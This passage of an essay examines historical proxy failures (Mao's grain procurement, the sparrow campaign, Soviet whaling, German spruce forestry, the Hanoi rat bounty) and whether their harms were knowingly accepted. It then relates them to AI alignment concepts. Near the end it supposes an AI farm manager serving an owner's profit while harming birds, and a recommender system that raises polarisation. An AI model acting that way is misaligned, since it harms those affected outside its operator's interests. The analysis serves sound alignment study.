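Another explanation is that provincial leaders took too much grain to advance their careers. Alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee ranked just below full members but had much less status and power, so they had more to gain from impressing Beijing. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that excess procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces governed by alternates. They linked this to about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people and concluded that political rank alone explained nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate.

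This paper is no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review (2023), in a notice also titled *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warned that the paper may contain errors that make its core findings "unreliable", and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had tested the idea differently, by comparing leaders who ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership. These leaders should be similar in most other respects, so a gap in procurement between them is better evidence that rank was the cause. Kung again found a difference, and the notice lists *The Emperor Strikes Back* among the papers that discuss the errors. The career explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

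Meng and colleagues also tested whether the provinces most zealous about the Great Leap suffered most. They measured zeal in five ways, including the growth of steel production and the share of people eating in communal dining halls. More productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. Famine mortality was 0.50 standard deviations higher where productivity was one standard deviation higher, but only 0.02 higher where zeal was one standard deviation higher. One of the five measures came from Kung and Chen's data, so the test isn't entirely independent of their disputed paper, but the result was similar when the analysis included each measure as a separate variable.

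Even if career incentives mattered a great deal, the famine was not purely a case of gaming. An ambitious leader who inflated the harvest gamed the production figures, but he then met the delivery target in full by sending Beijing real grain that villagers needed. Calling the famine largely adversarial because officials had their own reasons to lie accounts only for the false reports. Honest officials who delivered what the plan demanded would also have left people hungry after a bad harvest.

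### The sparrow campaign

The Great Leap also had a target that people met almost completely. In 1958 the government began a campaign to exterminate "four pests": rats, flies and mosquitoes, which spread disease, and sparrows, which eat grain. Dead sparrows were in effect a proxy for saved grain.

Millions of people destroyed nests, broke eggs, shot birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans so that sparrows could not land and dropped from exhaustion. Party newspapers printed how many sparrows provinces claimed to have killed. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about two billion birds killed in 1958 and 1959. Officials had reasons to inflate these numbers, but the killing did nearly wipe out the species in China.

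The target left out the sparrows' effect on insects. Adult sparrows eat grain, but they feed insects to their young, and in spring and summer insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of a fledgling's diet. Chinese biologists had objected on these grounds. After the killing, people reported swarms of crop pests, although nobody counted the insects systematically.

Nobody had counted the sparrows either, so Frank and colleagues estimated where they had lived by using modern sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation to score how well each county would suit them. They then compared harvests in 610 rural counties before and after 1958, using records that local historians compiled decades later, when there was less political pressure to falsify them. Before the campaign, harvests followed similar trends in counties with high and low scores. Afterwards, a county that scored one standard deviation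 higher had a 5.3 percent larger fall in rice output and an 8.7 percent larger fall in wheat.

The evidence that losing the sparrows hurt the crops is fairly good, though it depends on a map of where sparrows live now. Counties that suited sparrows might have suffered for some other reason, such as a more zealous local party, but several checks count against this. Provinces that reported killing more sparrows were not consistently keener on other Great Leap policies. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not decline in the same counties. Provinces that reported killing more sparrows also reported worse harvests. If they had inflated all their figures, they would have reported better harvests.

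Frank and colleagues roughly calculate that the campaign accounts for 19.6 percent of the crop losses during the famine and for about 1.95 million deaths. They put these deaths at 6.5 percent of the famine's toll, which implies a total of around 30 million. They would be about 12 percent of Coale's estimate of the total and 4 percent of Dikötter's.

The estimate for deaths is weaker than the one for crops. When Frank and colleagues used the full range of sparrow scores and averaged over 1958 to 1961, their estimate of the effect on death rates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect is clearer in 1960, the worst year of the famine, when counties in the upper half of the scores had about 13 more deaths per thousand people than counties in the lower half, against an average death rate of about 34 per thousand.

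Procurement again contributed to the deaths. Killing the sparrows lowered the actual harvest, *P* in the procurement formula, but the counties that lost the most grain had to deliver more of it, probably because the central government expected the campaign to increase their harvests. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the procurement rules. The campaign's deaths therefore overlap with those that Meng and colleagues attribute to procurement, and adding the two percentages would count some people twice.

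Gaming played little part in the damage the sparrow campaign did to crops. If every province had reported its dead sparrows accurately, there would have been just as few sparrows left to eat the insects. The campaign is a clear proxy failure because it damaged the harvest, which the government wanted to increase.

### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union signed an international convention to conserve whales in 1946, then secretly violated it for about three decades from 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the catch from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, including 178,726 that the Soviet Union never reported to the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits.

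The Soviet Union began whaling on a modest scale in 1932 and expanded it in 1946, partly because the country badly needed fats and oil after the Second World War. But the fleets went on catching huge numbers of whales when the country had little use for them. *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, Charles Homans's article in Pacific Standard, calls this perplexing because most environmental crimes at least make somebody rich.

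Homans attributes the whaling to how planners judged the fleets, in a passage that appears in The American Conservative's *The Brainless Evil Of The Soviet Union*. Planners treated whaling as a branch of fishing and measured it by gross product, mainly the mass of whales killed. Crews that met the target received large bonuses. If a fleet fell short, its captain could be demoted and its sailors fired. The measure did not reflect how many whales were left, whether they belonged to a protected species, or whether anyone wanted the products. Ivashchenko and Clapham also blame the planning system, which often set high targets regardless of whether the whale populations could sustain them.

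The catches grew quickly once the fleets did. In the North Pacific, Soviet ships killed 3,269 sperm whales in 1961 and 15,205 in 1966. The Antarctic catch between 1946 and 1986 shows how far the official reports were from the truth:

| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue and pygmy blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
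| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |

A Soviet account of the 1957–58 season, which Ivashchenko and Clapham quote, suggests that crews did not simply kill whales and abandon them. One fleet killed 1,500 humpbacks in less than a month, limited only by its capacity to process the carcasses. Writers often say that much of the catch was wasted, and some of it may have been. Processing a whale doesn't mean that crews used all of it or that anybody needed the products.

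The whalers' false reports to the International Whaling Commission mainly protected the hunt from foreign regulators. The whales counted towards the plan were mostly real, so a captain who was completely honest with Moscow would have had to kill just as many to earn the bonus.

In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets illegally killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were catching too many males. To reduce the pressure on males, it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged whalers to kill the smaller females, whose numbers were already severely depleted. This is a clear case of gaming, and the commission's rule would have been reasonable if the reports had been true.

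Whales bore most of the harm, but the whaling industry suffered too. The humpback catches caused a population crash in the Southern Hemisphere, and shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) warns that Soviet catches may have permanently ruined the chances of recovery for right whales in the eastern North Pacific. The Soviet industry also depleted the stocks it depended on, which was one reason its fleets shut down.

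Whale populations would probably have declined without Soviet planning. Commercial whalers from other countries also killed too many whales, often legally, because the commission set its limits too high. Japan also falsified some of its sperm whale records, though on a smaller scale. Profit leaves out the future of the whales much as a planned catch target does. The Soviet record is therefore good evidence that hunting without regard for how many whales remain destroys their populations, but weaker evidence that state targets are worse than profit. Soviet planners differed in that they kept rewarding catches when there was little demand for them, whereas a company that could not sell its whale products would have had a reason to stop.

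### German forestry

The oldest of these cases began in the late 18th century, when officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests. The political scientist James C. Scott made it famous in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In his account, foresters measured a forest by its yield of saleable wood, which they calculated from tables based on a standard tree. They later replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. These forests were easy to count, manage and cut.

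The tables left out nearly everything else in the forest. Villagers had used the forest for grazing, firewood, animal bedding, berries and medicines, and many lost access to these. The tables also omitted the fungi, insects and rotting wood that kept the soil fertile.

The first crop of spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up, but the second often did much worse. Scott relies here on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30 percent after two or three generations of pure spruce.

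The decline is harder to blame on the planting method than Scott's account suggests. Villagers in many places had raked up fallen leaves and needles for generations, which also strips nutrients from the soil. Foresters also had no untouched matching forest for comparison, unlike the Minnesota researchers, who had unselected Holsteins. And growth did not keep falling. Pretzsch and colleagues (2014) studied some of the oldest experimental forest plots in Central Europe and found that spruce and beech stands were adding volume 10 to 30 percent faster than in 1960, mainly because of warmer temperatures and longer growing seasons. Planting only spruce may still have reduced growth, since a mixed forest might have done better, but these results rule out a simple story of permanent decline.

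The historian Joachim Radkau has argued that rulers used exaggerated warnings of a wood shortage to gain control over forests that villagers depended on. If so, the villagers' loss was not entirely an oversight.

None of the damage Scott describes required anyone to cheat. The foresters wanted timber, counted it reasonably accurately, and got it. Spruce takes most of a century to reach harvest, so the people who planted the first crop died before anyone could measure the second.

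## Did the people in charge know what they were giving up?

Unlike the foresters who planted the first spruce, people in the other cases often had good information about the damage. A common objection to using these cases as evidence about AI is based on this fact.

In the strongest version of the objection, breeders, ministers and party leaders heard about the damage, often from their own experts. They carried on because they cared more about cheap chicken, grain exports or a fulfilled plan than about the chickens, the peasants or the whales. Some of them punished the people who told them. They would have rejected a better-written target that counted the damage. On this view, the cases are about who held power and what they wanted, so they offer no lessons about badly written objectives.

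If this is right, it does most harm to conclusion B, that the makers of an objective will fail to notice what they omitted. People who noticed and carried on can't be evidence for that. (Whether a harm that somebody knowingly accepted can still count as a failure of the objective is a separate question.)

"They knew" can mean several things. A geneticist may know something that the directors of a breeding company have never heard. A minister may hear a warning and sincerely disbelieve it, or know that a policy does some harm but not how much. The most useful evidence shows what the people who could change the target had been told, when they were told it, and what they did next. A principal who learns of the harm and keeps the target is making a knowing trade-off from then on, even if the original choice of target was an honest mistake.

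### Breeders and geneticists

Geneticists had early reason to expect trouble. In 1951 Lerner and Dempster reported that progress in selecting chickens for longer shanks had slowed, partly because the birds with the longest shanks left fewer offspring. In 1965 Leach and Nesheim described the leg cartilage disorder now called tibial dyschondroplasia and reported that heredity affected it. Both findings were published while broilers were still fairly small, though neither was enough to predict that a quarter of commercial broilers would one day walk badly.

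By then, British readers had also learned about broiler sheds, battery cages and veal crates from Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964). The public outcry led the government to appoint a committee under the zoologist Francis Rogers Brambell, which reported in December 1965. The book and the report are good evidence that the government and the public knew about the conditions in intensive farming. They are weaker evidence that anyone in charge understood what breeding for growth was doing to the birds' bodies, because both dealt mainly with how farmers housed and handled animals.

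Witnesses told the Brambell committee that growth and egg production were the only objective measures of welfare, because a suffering animal would produce less. The committee rejected this as too simple and noted that growth can be a symptom of disease. After the committee's report in 1965, it was hard for anyone in British farming to claim in good faith that a fast-growing bird must be healthy.

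In 1978, a scientific meeting held a session on the side effects of breeding. A French researcher said that selecting beef cattle for muscle growth had made calving more difficult. He said breeders were having some success in remedying such effects while still selecting for more muscle, but warned that the conflict between these two goals might keep growing and could become irreversible for the species.

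Another speaker discussed mice selected for body weight. Large mice bred poorly, largely because they were fat. He recommended controlling the side effects by restricting the animals' food, since separating the good and bad effects genetically would be difficult and inefficient. Farmers use the same remedy on the parents of broilers, rationing them to a third of what they would eat, so they must have known from the start that the birds would be hungry.

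Other researchers at the meeting were working out how much weight each trait should have in a breeding programme. One group wrote an equation for the cost of producing a kilogram of lean meat, then calculated how much that cost changed with each trait. This method weights a trait by its effect on the cost, so lameness counts for little if the chicken still reaches its selling weight. The scientists at the meeting could therefore discuss side effects in one talk and derive a purely financial objective in another without contradiction.

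Breeders kept selecting for growth. In the Alberta comparison, nearly three quarters of the weight that broilers gained between the 1957 and 2005 strains came after 1978. In 1992 Kestin and colleagues reported that 26 percent of the British broilers they examined walked badly enough to compromise their welfare. They compared different strains, so the link with breeding was plain. In the larger British survey of 2008, the figure was 27.6 percent. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but after the 1992 study the later result was no surprise.

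Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe many of the side effects of breeding for production as "unintended". The effects probably were unintended, but people can foresee an effect without intending it. Van Marle-Köster and Visser write that selection for muscle "inadvertently" led to double muscling, a condition in beef cattle that makes calving harder and lowers the survival of calves. But the French speaker in 1978 had already analysed double muscling, including its uses. Belgian Blue breeders went on to make it the hallmark of their breed, and vets deliver most purebred Belgian Blue calves by caesarean section. Van Marle-Köster and Visser also say that the economic value of traits historically drove breeding objectives, which fits a knowing trade-off at least as well as an accident.

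American dairy breeders had the example of Norway, where breeders added fertility and udder health to their selection index in the 1970s. The United States had no official evaluation of cows' fertility until 2003. American breeders must have known about the fertility problem by the 1990s, though they may have thought it was small or that farmers could manage it through feeding and care.

The breeding cases were less deliberate than this suggests, partly because nobody ever faced the whole trade-off at once. No breeder in 1957 chose between a 900-gram bird that could walk and a 4,200-gram bird that often couldn't. Each generation was slightly heavier than the last, and the extra harm in any one generation was small and hard to separate from the effects of feed, lighting and disease.

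The second is that some companies did respond. Kapell and colleagues (2012) reported on 25 years of selection for better leg health in lines owned by the breeding company Aviagen. So from about the mid-1980s, at least one large breeder gave leg health some weight in its objective while it continued to select for growth. It accepted less of each trait to get more of the other, and the people who chose the balance knew roughly what they were doing.

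### What Beijing knew, and when

The Great Leap began with very inaccurate information. The official figure for China's 1958 grain harvest was 375 million tons, but the real harvest was about 200 million. Mao Zedong seems to have believed there was extra grain. When he visited Xushui, a county near Beijing, in August of that year, he discussed with local officials what to do with it.

Mao also saw quite early that the Great Leap Forward could kill people. In November 1958 he told officials at a meeting in Wuchang that if they took on too many construction projects at once, a tenth of the population or more might die, and that he would then lose his post and perhaps his head. He was telling them to cut back, though writers sometimes quote the remark as a sign of indifference.

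In the spring of 1959 Mao behaved much like a principal correcting a mistake. In April he read a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food, and had it rushed to the leaders of those provinces. Later that month he wrote to officials down to the village production teams, urging them to set targets they could meet and to report harvests honestly.

This ended at Lushan, a mountain resort where the party leadership met in July and August 1959. Many attendees expected a further retreat from the Leap. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had visited villages in his home province of Hunan the previous year and doubted the harvest figures. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements and then criticised its exaggerated reports and fanaticism. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading a clique against the party, and dismissed him.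 Over the following months the party branded more than three million people as right-wing opportunists.

The leaders who punished Peng also conceded part of his point. At the end of the same gathering, they cut the official harvest for 1958 from 375 to 250 million tons and the target for 1959 from 525 to 275 million. They could no longer say they trusted the reports. But the new figures were still far too high. The 1959 harvest came to about 170 million tons. The state nevertheless increased its gross procurement from about 59 million tons in 1958 to about 67 million in 1959, although it later sold some back to villages.

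Most of the deaths came after Lushan. By then local officials had seen what happened to people who reported bad news. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people in Henan, roughly a million died, most of them in the winter of 1959 to 1960. Officials there searched homes for hidden grain, intercepted letters and stopped people from leaving. Beijing got a full account only months later.

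After Lushan, false reports hid the extent of the famine, but the leaders also knew about it and accepted it. They did not know how bad things were in Xinyang, but they had themselves made honest reporting dangerous. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein, in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), calls Mao's conduct wilful and similarly distinguishes the first half of 1959, when Mao tried to moderate the policy, from what followed Lushan.

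The leaders also had an excuse for disbelieving reports of hunger. Villages had under-reported their harvests for years to keep grain back, and early in 1959 officials in Guangdong reported finding large hidden stores. A leader who heard that a county had no food could tell himself that the peasants were hiding it. This may have been an honest mistake for a while, but it became much less honest once people who said otherwise were losing their posts.

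### The dispute over Mao's remark

Some historians think Mao's own words settle whether he knew what he was giving up. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), quotes him saying at a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959 that when there is not enough to eat, it is "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half can eat their fill. Read literally, the remark shows Mao knowingly accepting the deaths of some people in order to feed the rest.

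Anthony Garnaut disputes this reading in *Hard Facts and Half-Truths* (2013). He argues that Dikötter took the remark out of context, and that Mao was discussing industrial projects at a time when the government had started more of them than it had materials for. On his reading, the hungry people were a metaphor for projects short of steel and cement, and Mao meant that it was better to finish half of them than to starve them all.

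Garnaut's reading fits the subject of the discussion better, and it fits what Mao did over the next five weeks, when he circulated the hunger report and told village officials to be honest. It would be odd to do this after deciding to let half the peasants die. But Dikötter has other evidence besides this remark. He reports that at the same meeting Mao urged officials to procure up to a third of the grain, much more than before.

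Whether Mao meant the remark literally changes the date at which the leaders accepted mass starvation by only a few months. If he did, they accepted it in March 1959. If he meant it as a metaphor, they still knew of widespread hunger by April, punished a minister for criticising the policy in July, and took more grain from a smaller harvest that autumn. China exported about 2.7 million tons of grain in 1960, the worst year, and began importing on a large scale only in 1961.

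### The Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933

Historians have argued for much longer about intent in the Soviet famine, which came earlier and had a similar mechanism. The state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died.

Robert Conquest argued in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) that Stalin used the famine as a weapon against the Ukrainian peasantry. Anne Applebaum argues more specifically in *Red Famine* (2017) that collectivisation caused hunger across the Soviet Union, and that Stalin made a series of decisions in the autumn of 1932 that deepened it in Ukraine. The authorities blacklisted villages that missed their quotas and cut them off from trade. Search teams took other food as well as grain. In January 1933 the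 government stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food.

Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence that Stalin set out to starve Ukrainians. They describe leaders who overestimated the harvest, pressed on with a brutal policy, and then struggled with a crisis they had neither expected nor wanted. The government reduced Ukraine's procurement quota more than once and sent some food and seed in 1933, though far too little and far too late. It would have had no reason to do either if it had wanted a famine.

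The two sides are closer than they look. Davies and Wheatcroft quote a 2003 letter in which Conquest told them he did not believe Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine. Conquest thought Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent but put other Soviet interests ahead of feeding the starving, which is almost exactly a knowing trade-off.

Nobody in this dispute claims that the leaders were ignorant in 1933. In April of that year the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin describing how officials in his district tortured farmers to make them give up grain. Stalin sent some food, and replied that the farmers were waging a silent war against Soviet power. The open question is whether Stalin accepted the hunger in Ukraine while pursuing other aims or whether the hunger was one of his aims. If Applebaum is right that it was an aim, then for some months the Ukrainian famine was not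 a proxy failure, because the peasants' suffering served the government's purpose. Nobody had left their survival out of the objective by accident, so it would be a mistake to cite that part of the famine as evidence about incomplete objectives.

China in 1959 is different because hardly any historian argues that Mao wanted the peasants to starve. Historians disagree about how much starvation he was prepared to accept, and how early he was prepared to accept it.

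### Whales, sparrows and spruce

Soviet whaling comes closest to what the objection describes. Scientists sailed with the fleets and recorded what the crews caught. Alfred Berzin, a biologist at the Pacific fisheries institute in Vladivostok, later described in a memoir how researchers had warned that the fleets were destroying the whale stocks. The ministry in Moscow had the true catch figures, although the International Whaling Commission received false ones.

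Charles Homans tells a story in Pacific Standard about a scientist who warned Aleksandr Ishkov, the fisheries minister, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales if the whaling did not change. Ishkov answered that the grandchildren were not the ones who could remove him from his job. People who had been on the losing side first wrote the story down long after the event, so the wording may have become more pointed over time. But it fits the catch records, which show that the fleets kept killing protected species for years after the scientists warned the ministry.

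The answer also creates a difficulty for the objection. Ishkov was afraid of missing the plan, and he did not claim that the oil and meat were worth more than the whales. He and his ministry knew about the damage, but he had to satisfy the planners above him who set his targets, and it is much less clear how closely they followed humpback numbers.

The sparrow campaign shows that leaders can be warned of a loss without knowingly trading it for something else. Chinese zoologists had objected well before 1958. At a meeting in 1956, the biologist Zhu Xi told a story about Frederick the Great, who had supposedly wiped out Prussia's sparrows and then had to bring them back when insects attacked the crops. Other scientists examined sparrows' stomachs to see what they ate. The leaders went ahead with the campaign anyway.

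But the leaders were killing sparrows to save grain, so they couldn't sensibly have chosen to lose grain in order to kill sparrows. They must have disbelieved the zoologists, or never properly listened to them. The loss of the crops was a specification error in the sense used here, however many people had warned them. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests.

Officials in the German forests knew that villagers were losing their firewood and grazing, but not that the second crop of spruce would grow poorly. They were prosecuting villagers for taking wood, and the conflict was public by 1842, when Karl Marx wrote newspaper articles attacking a Rhineland bill on wood theft. The poor growth took decades to appear, and a prominent critique, Karl Gayer's book in favour of mixed forests, came out in 1886, about a century after the method began. Foresters who kept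 planting pure spruce after that had at least been told about the risk.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

The bounty on rats' tails in colonial Hanoi looks like the best example of an innocent mistake, but one critic thinks even this was about power.

The historian Michael Vann found the story in the French colonial archives and tells it in an interview with Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In the 1890s the French built modern sewers in Hanoi. These mostly served the French part of the city, while about 90 percent of residents were crowded into the old town, which had little more than gutters. Brown rats arriving by ship and train found the sewers ideal and sometimes climbed up the pipes into French toilets. Scientists had recently linked rats' fleas to plague, so officials panicked.

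Officials first sent Vietnamese sewer workers to hunt the rats. After the workers went on strike, the city offered a bounty instead. Vann found about a hundred forms recording the number of rats killed each day from April to July 1902. The daily count began at a few hundred, soon reached between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and peaked above 20,000. It then dropped, and the last form recorded no rats. After about three months, the officials discovered that people were farming rats and that smugglers were bringing them in from all over Tonkin, as the French called northern Vietnam.

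Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, argues that the count of dead rats in Hanoi was part of a set of exploitative practices meant to build an ideal France in Asia, rather than a faulty proxy. French sewers in a tropical climate were a perfect home for rats, he says, and sending local people in to bring out dead ones could never have solved the problem. The goal was impossible, so no measure of it could have worked. He also doubts that greed explains the cheating. In an experiment he and his colleagues ran, people could lie about a coin flip to earn money they did not deserve. They cheated when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the rules were clear and fair. He suggests that the residents of Hanoi were finding a way to keep everyone happy under rules that nobody could meet.

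Fernández-Dols was criticising the article by John and colleagues, who replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024). They agree with much of his case, including that proxies in social systems often serve to keep power structures in place and that recreating France in Vietnam was a goal worth abandoning. But they think he goes too far in blaming goals instead of proxies. In their view, a proxy can only fail or succeed relative to somebody's goal, and there is no single correct goal to judge it by. The bounty failed relative to the officials' goal of having fewer rats, whatever else the colonial government was trying to do.

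Braganza and colleagues also distinguish *open* proxy failures, in which the proxy was poor to begin with for reasons unrelated to people pursuing it, from *closed* ones, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. They do not apply this distinction to Hanoi, but rat farming there was a closed failure, because nobody would have bred rats without the bounty. The sewers suggest an open failure as well, because killing rats may do little good while thousands more have somewhere warm to breed.

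There is some evidence for the open failure too. John and colleagues report that while the city was still paying for whole rats, the number of dead rats handed in rose exponentially but the population underground seemed unaffected. Smuggling might also explain this. Still, the report means that a bounty with perfectly honest rat-catchers might have disappointed the French, though it would have worked better than the real one.

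The coin-flip experiment is weaker support for Fernández-Dols because its participants were not poor people under foreign rule deciding whether to breed rats for cash. According to a review in World History Connected, Vann's book depicts the exploitation of the bounty as an act of agency and resistance. That may be true of some residents, but smugglers in the countryside, far from Hanoi's sewers, presumably did it for the money. There may have been more than one motive, and the officials' mistake would be the same under any of them.

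The officials knew that the sewers were filthy and possibly infected and sent Vietnamese workers into them anyway, so Fernández-Dols is right that they accepted that danger knowingly. But they did not know about the rat farms, and they ended the bounty after finding out. Vann told Franceschini that the French came to regard harsher measures as more effective, including burning the belongings and often the homes of the sick. The French used these measures even though people hated them. Colonial power therefore explains a good deal about who suffered in Hanoi, but it does not explain why a government that was afraid of rats ended up paying people to breed them.

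### How the harms changed class

The deliberate-choice objection holds for the later years of many of these cases, but often not for the beginning. The relevant evidence for conclusion B is how long a harm went on before somebody who could stop it found out. In Hanoi this took about three months. The Chinese leaders had clear reports of hunger within a year of launching the Leap. With broilers it probably took a decade or two, and with spruce most of a century. The delay was longest where the damage built up slowly and no one had an interest in reporting it.

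The dates below are approximate. "Known" means that people who could have changed the target knew, or at least that the information had been published where they would have seen it.

| Harm | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lameness and disease in broilers | Unforeseen in its scale (1950s) | Known and largely accepted by 1992 at the latest |
| Hunger of broilers' parents | Known and accepted | No change |
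| Falling fertility in American dairy cows | Unforeseen | Known by the 1990s, and accepted until about 2003 |
| Difficult calving in double-muscled cattle | Unclear | Known and accepted by 1978 |
| Great Leap famine | Hidden by false reports (1958) | Known in part by April 1959; after Lushan, accepted in outline while false reports hid the worst of it |
| Crops lost after the sparrow campaign | Unforeseen by the leaders, despite warnings | Known by 1960, and not accepted |
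| Soviet famine | Unforeseen in its scale, according to Davies and Wheatcroft | Known and accepted by early 1933, or intended in Ukraine, if Applebaum is right |
| Destruction of whale stocks | Known and accepted by the Soviet ministry; hidden from the whaling commission by false reports | No change at the ministry while the illegal hunt lasted |
| Villagers' loss of the German forests | Known and accepted | No change |
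| Poor second crops of spruce | Unforeseen | Known as a risk by 1886, and often accepted |
| Danger to Hanoi's sewer workers | Known and accepted | The workers went on strike |
| Rat farming in Hanoi | Unforeseen, then hidden by false evidence of dead rats | Known after about three months, and not accepted |

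## If the harm was knowingly accepted, is it still a failure of the objective?

Most poultry breeders went on selecting for growth long after researchers had linked it to lameness. Whether their objective failed depends on whose wants we compare it with. Things can go wrong in three places:

- The *specification gap* is between what the principal wants and the objective it sets. Officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid for tails.
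- The *execution gap* is between the objective and what the agents do. Chinese villagers hid grain that the plan required them to deliver.
- The *social gap* is between what the principal wants and what is good for others. Farmers who ration the parents of broilers get the fertile eggs they want, and the birds go hungry.

Hanoi's rat farmers belong under the specification gap, perhaps surprisingly. They supplied exactly what the bounty paid for.

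Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) makes similar distinctions for AI. It describes three steps at which a principal's aim can get lost: working out what the principal wants, conveying it to the AI system, and getting the system to act on it. Mistakes in the first two steps create a specification gap, and mistakes in the third create an execution gap. The paper calls a system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's. *Social alignment* requires the system to take into account everyone it affects.

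Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed to learn this, they class it as a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. If he learns of it and does not change course, they class it as a failure of social alignment, even though the software and the harm are the same.

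The version in which Mark carries on is a knowing trade-off. Once a principal has seen the harm and freely kept the target, the target matches what the principal wants, all things considered. Any failure is then in the social gap.

Accepting a harm to others isn't always a failure, though. Korinek and Balwit say that social alignment doesn't require removing every such harm, only weighing it as society would. The result depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Suppose a faster-growing chicken makes 100 shoppers better off by 1 unit each and 50 birds worse off by 4 units each. The total is +100 if we count only the shoppers, but −100 if we also count the birds.

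### Narrow and wide alignment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", and called this *intent alignment*. This definition is even narrower than direct alignment in one respect, because a system that tries but makes mistakes still counts as aligned.

Korinek and Balwit point out that under an earlier version of Christiano's definition, the operator may want something that greatly harms other people. They also complain that many definitions refer to "our" goals or values without making clear whether "our" means one owner or all of humanity.

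Suppose an AI system manages a broiler farm for an owner who knows that lame birds are profitable and wants the profit. If the system does what the owner wants, it is aligned in Christiano's sense. If chickens count, it is still misaligned in the wide sense, which requires a system to be good for everyone it affects. Better engineering could help with a specification gap or an execution gap, but it would only make this farm more efficient. Korinek and Balwit think social alignment will generally need outside pressure, such as laws and social norms.

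Cases where people knowingly accepted the harm therefore don't weaken conclusion A, because hard optimisation damages a bird's legs whether or not the breeder knows it will. They can't support conclusion B, that makers will fail to notice what they omitted. They have no bearing on conclusion C, which concerns unwanted aims in an AI system, because those belong to the execution gap.

### When nobody sets the whole objective

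The chicken industry has no single decision-maker who weighed the options and chose these harms, although the objection that people chose them assumes one. Breeding companies supply the parent birds. Integrators, companies that combine several stages of production, often contract farmers to raise the chicks. Retailers decide what to stock, shoppers decide what to buy, and voters can sometimes ban a practice. Each group sets part of the objective, and a business that gives more weight to healthy legs may lose customers to one that doesn't.

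Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulates this kind of pressure. Agents compete on a proxy, see how their rivals score, and adjust their effort. Some of the losers drop out, and offspring of the winners replace them. The model describes the quality of the proxy by the angle between the proxy and the goal:

*i* = cos(angle)

Work aimed purely at the proxy still helps the goal somewhat at 60 degrees, where *i* is 0.5. It doesn't help at 90 degrees, and it harms the goal at 120 degrees, where *i* is −0.5.

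The agents in this model know what the goal is and care about it to some extent. Competition still pulls them towards the proxy, and how far they move depends on how good the proxy is and how much they care about the goal. So people can neglect a goal they all know about without anyone making a mistake. A simulation can't show that this happened in poultry farming, but Dutch supermarkets later ran something close to a test.

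The supermarkets had agreed with farmers and processors that by 2020 they would sell fresh chicken only from birds raised to a higher standard, called the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would grow by about 50 grams a day instead of 66 and have slightly more space. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, found that the agreement restricted competition and did not qualify for an exception.

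*Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) describes how a supermarket chain risked losing price-conscious customers if it switched to the new chicken alone, and risked breaking the law if it coordinated the switch with other chains. ACM's economists had surveyed 1,603 people and estimated that they would pay 82 cents more per kilogram for the new chicken, while the expected price increase was €1.46.

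This survey is hard to believe. It also found that people would pay nearly €12 more per kilogram for free-range chicken, but free-range had a share of only 20 percent at the supermarket chain Albert Heijn in 2017.

Events after the ruling count against the argument from competition. By July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had introduced its own version of the Chicken of Tomorrow. According to ACM's *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'*, fast-growing breeds have almost disappeared from Dutch supermarkets, and standards are now higher than the blocked agreement would have required. ACM has an interest in showing that its ruling did no harm, but Bos and colleagues also report that the new chicken spread quickly.

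The chains may have managed this because they were all under similar pressure. An animal welfare group, Wakker Dier, had been publicly shaming retailers that sold cheap, fast-growing chicken. The chains also had a common standard to copy from the failed agreement.

Dutch farmers who exported their chickens had less reason to stop raising fast-growing breeds. Wageningen University's *Five questions about chicken meat in supermarkets* reports that 65 percent of broilers were still fast-growing in 2020. Competition seems to keep harmful practices going, but mainly where nobody is pressing all the competitors to change at once.

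### Voting against caged eggs and buying them

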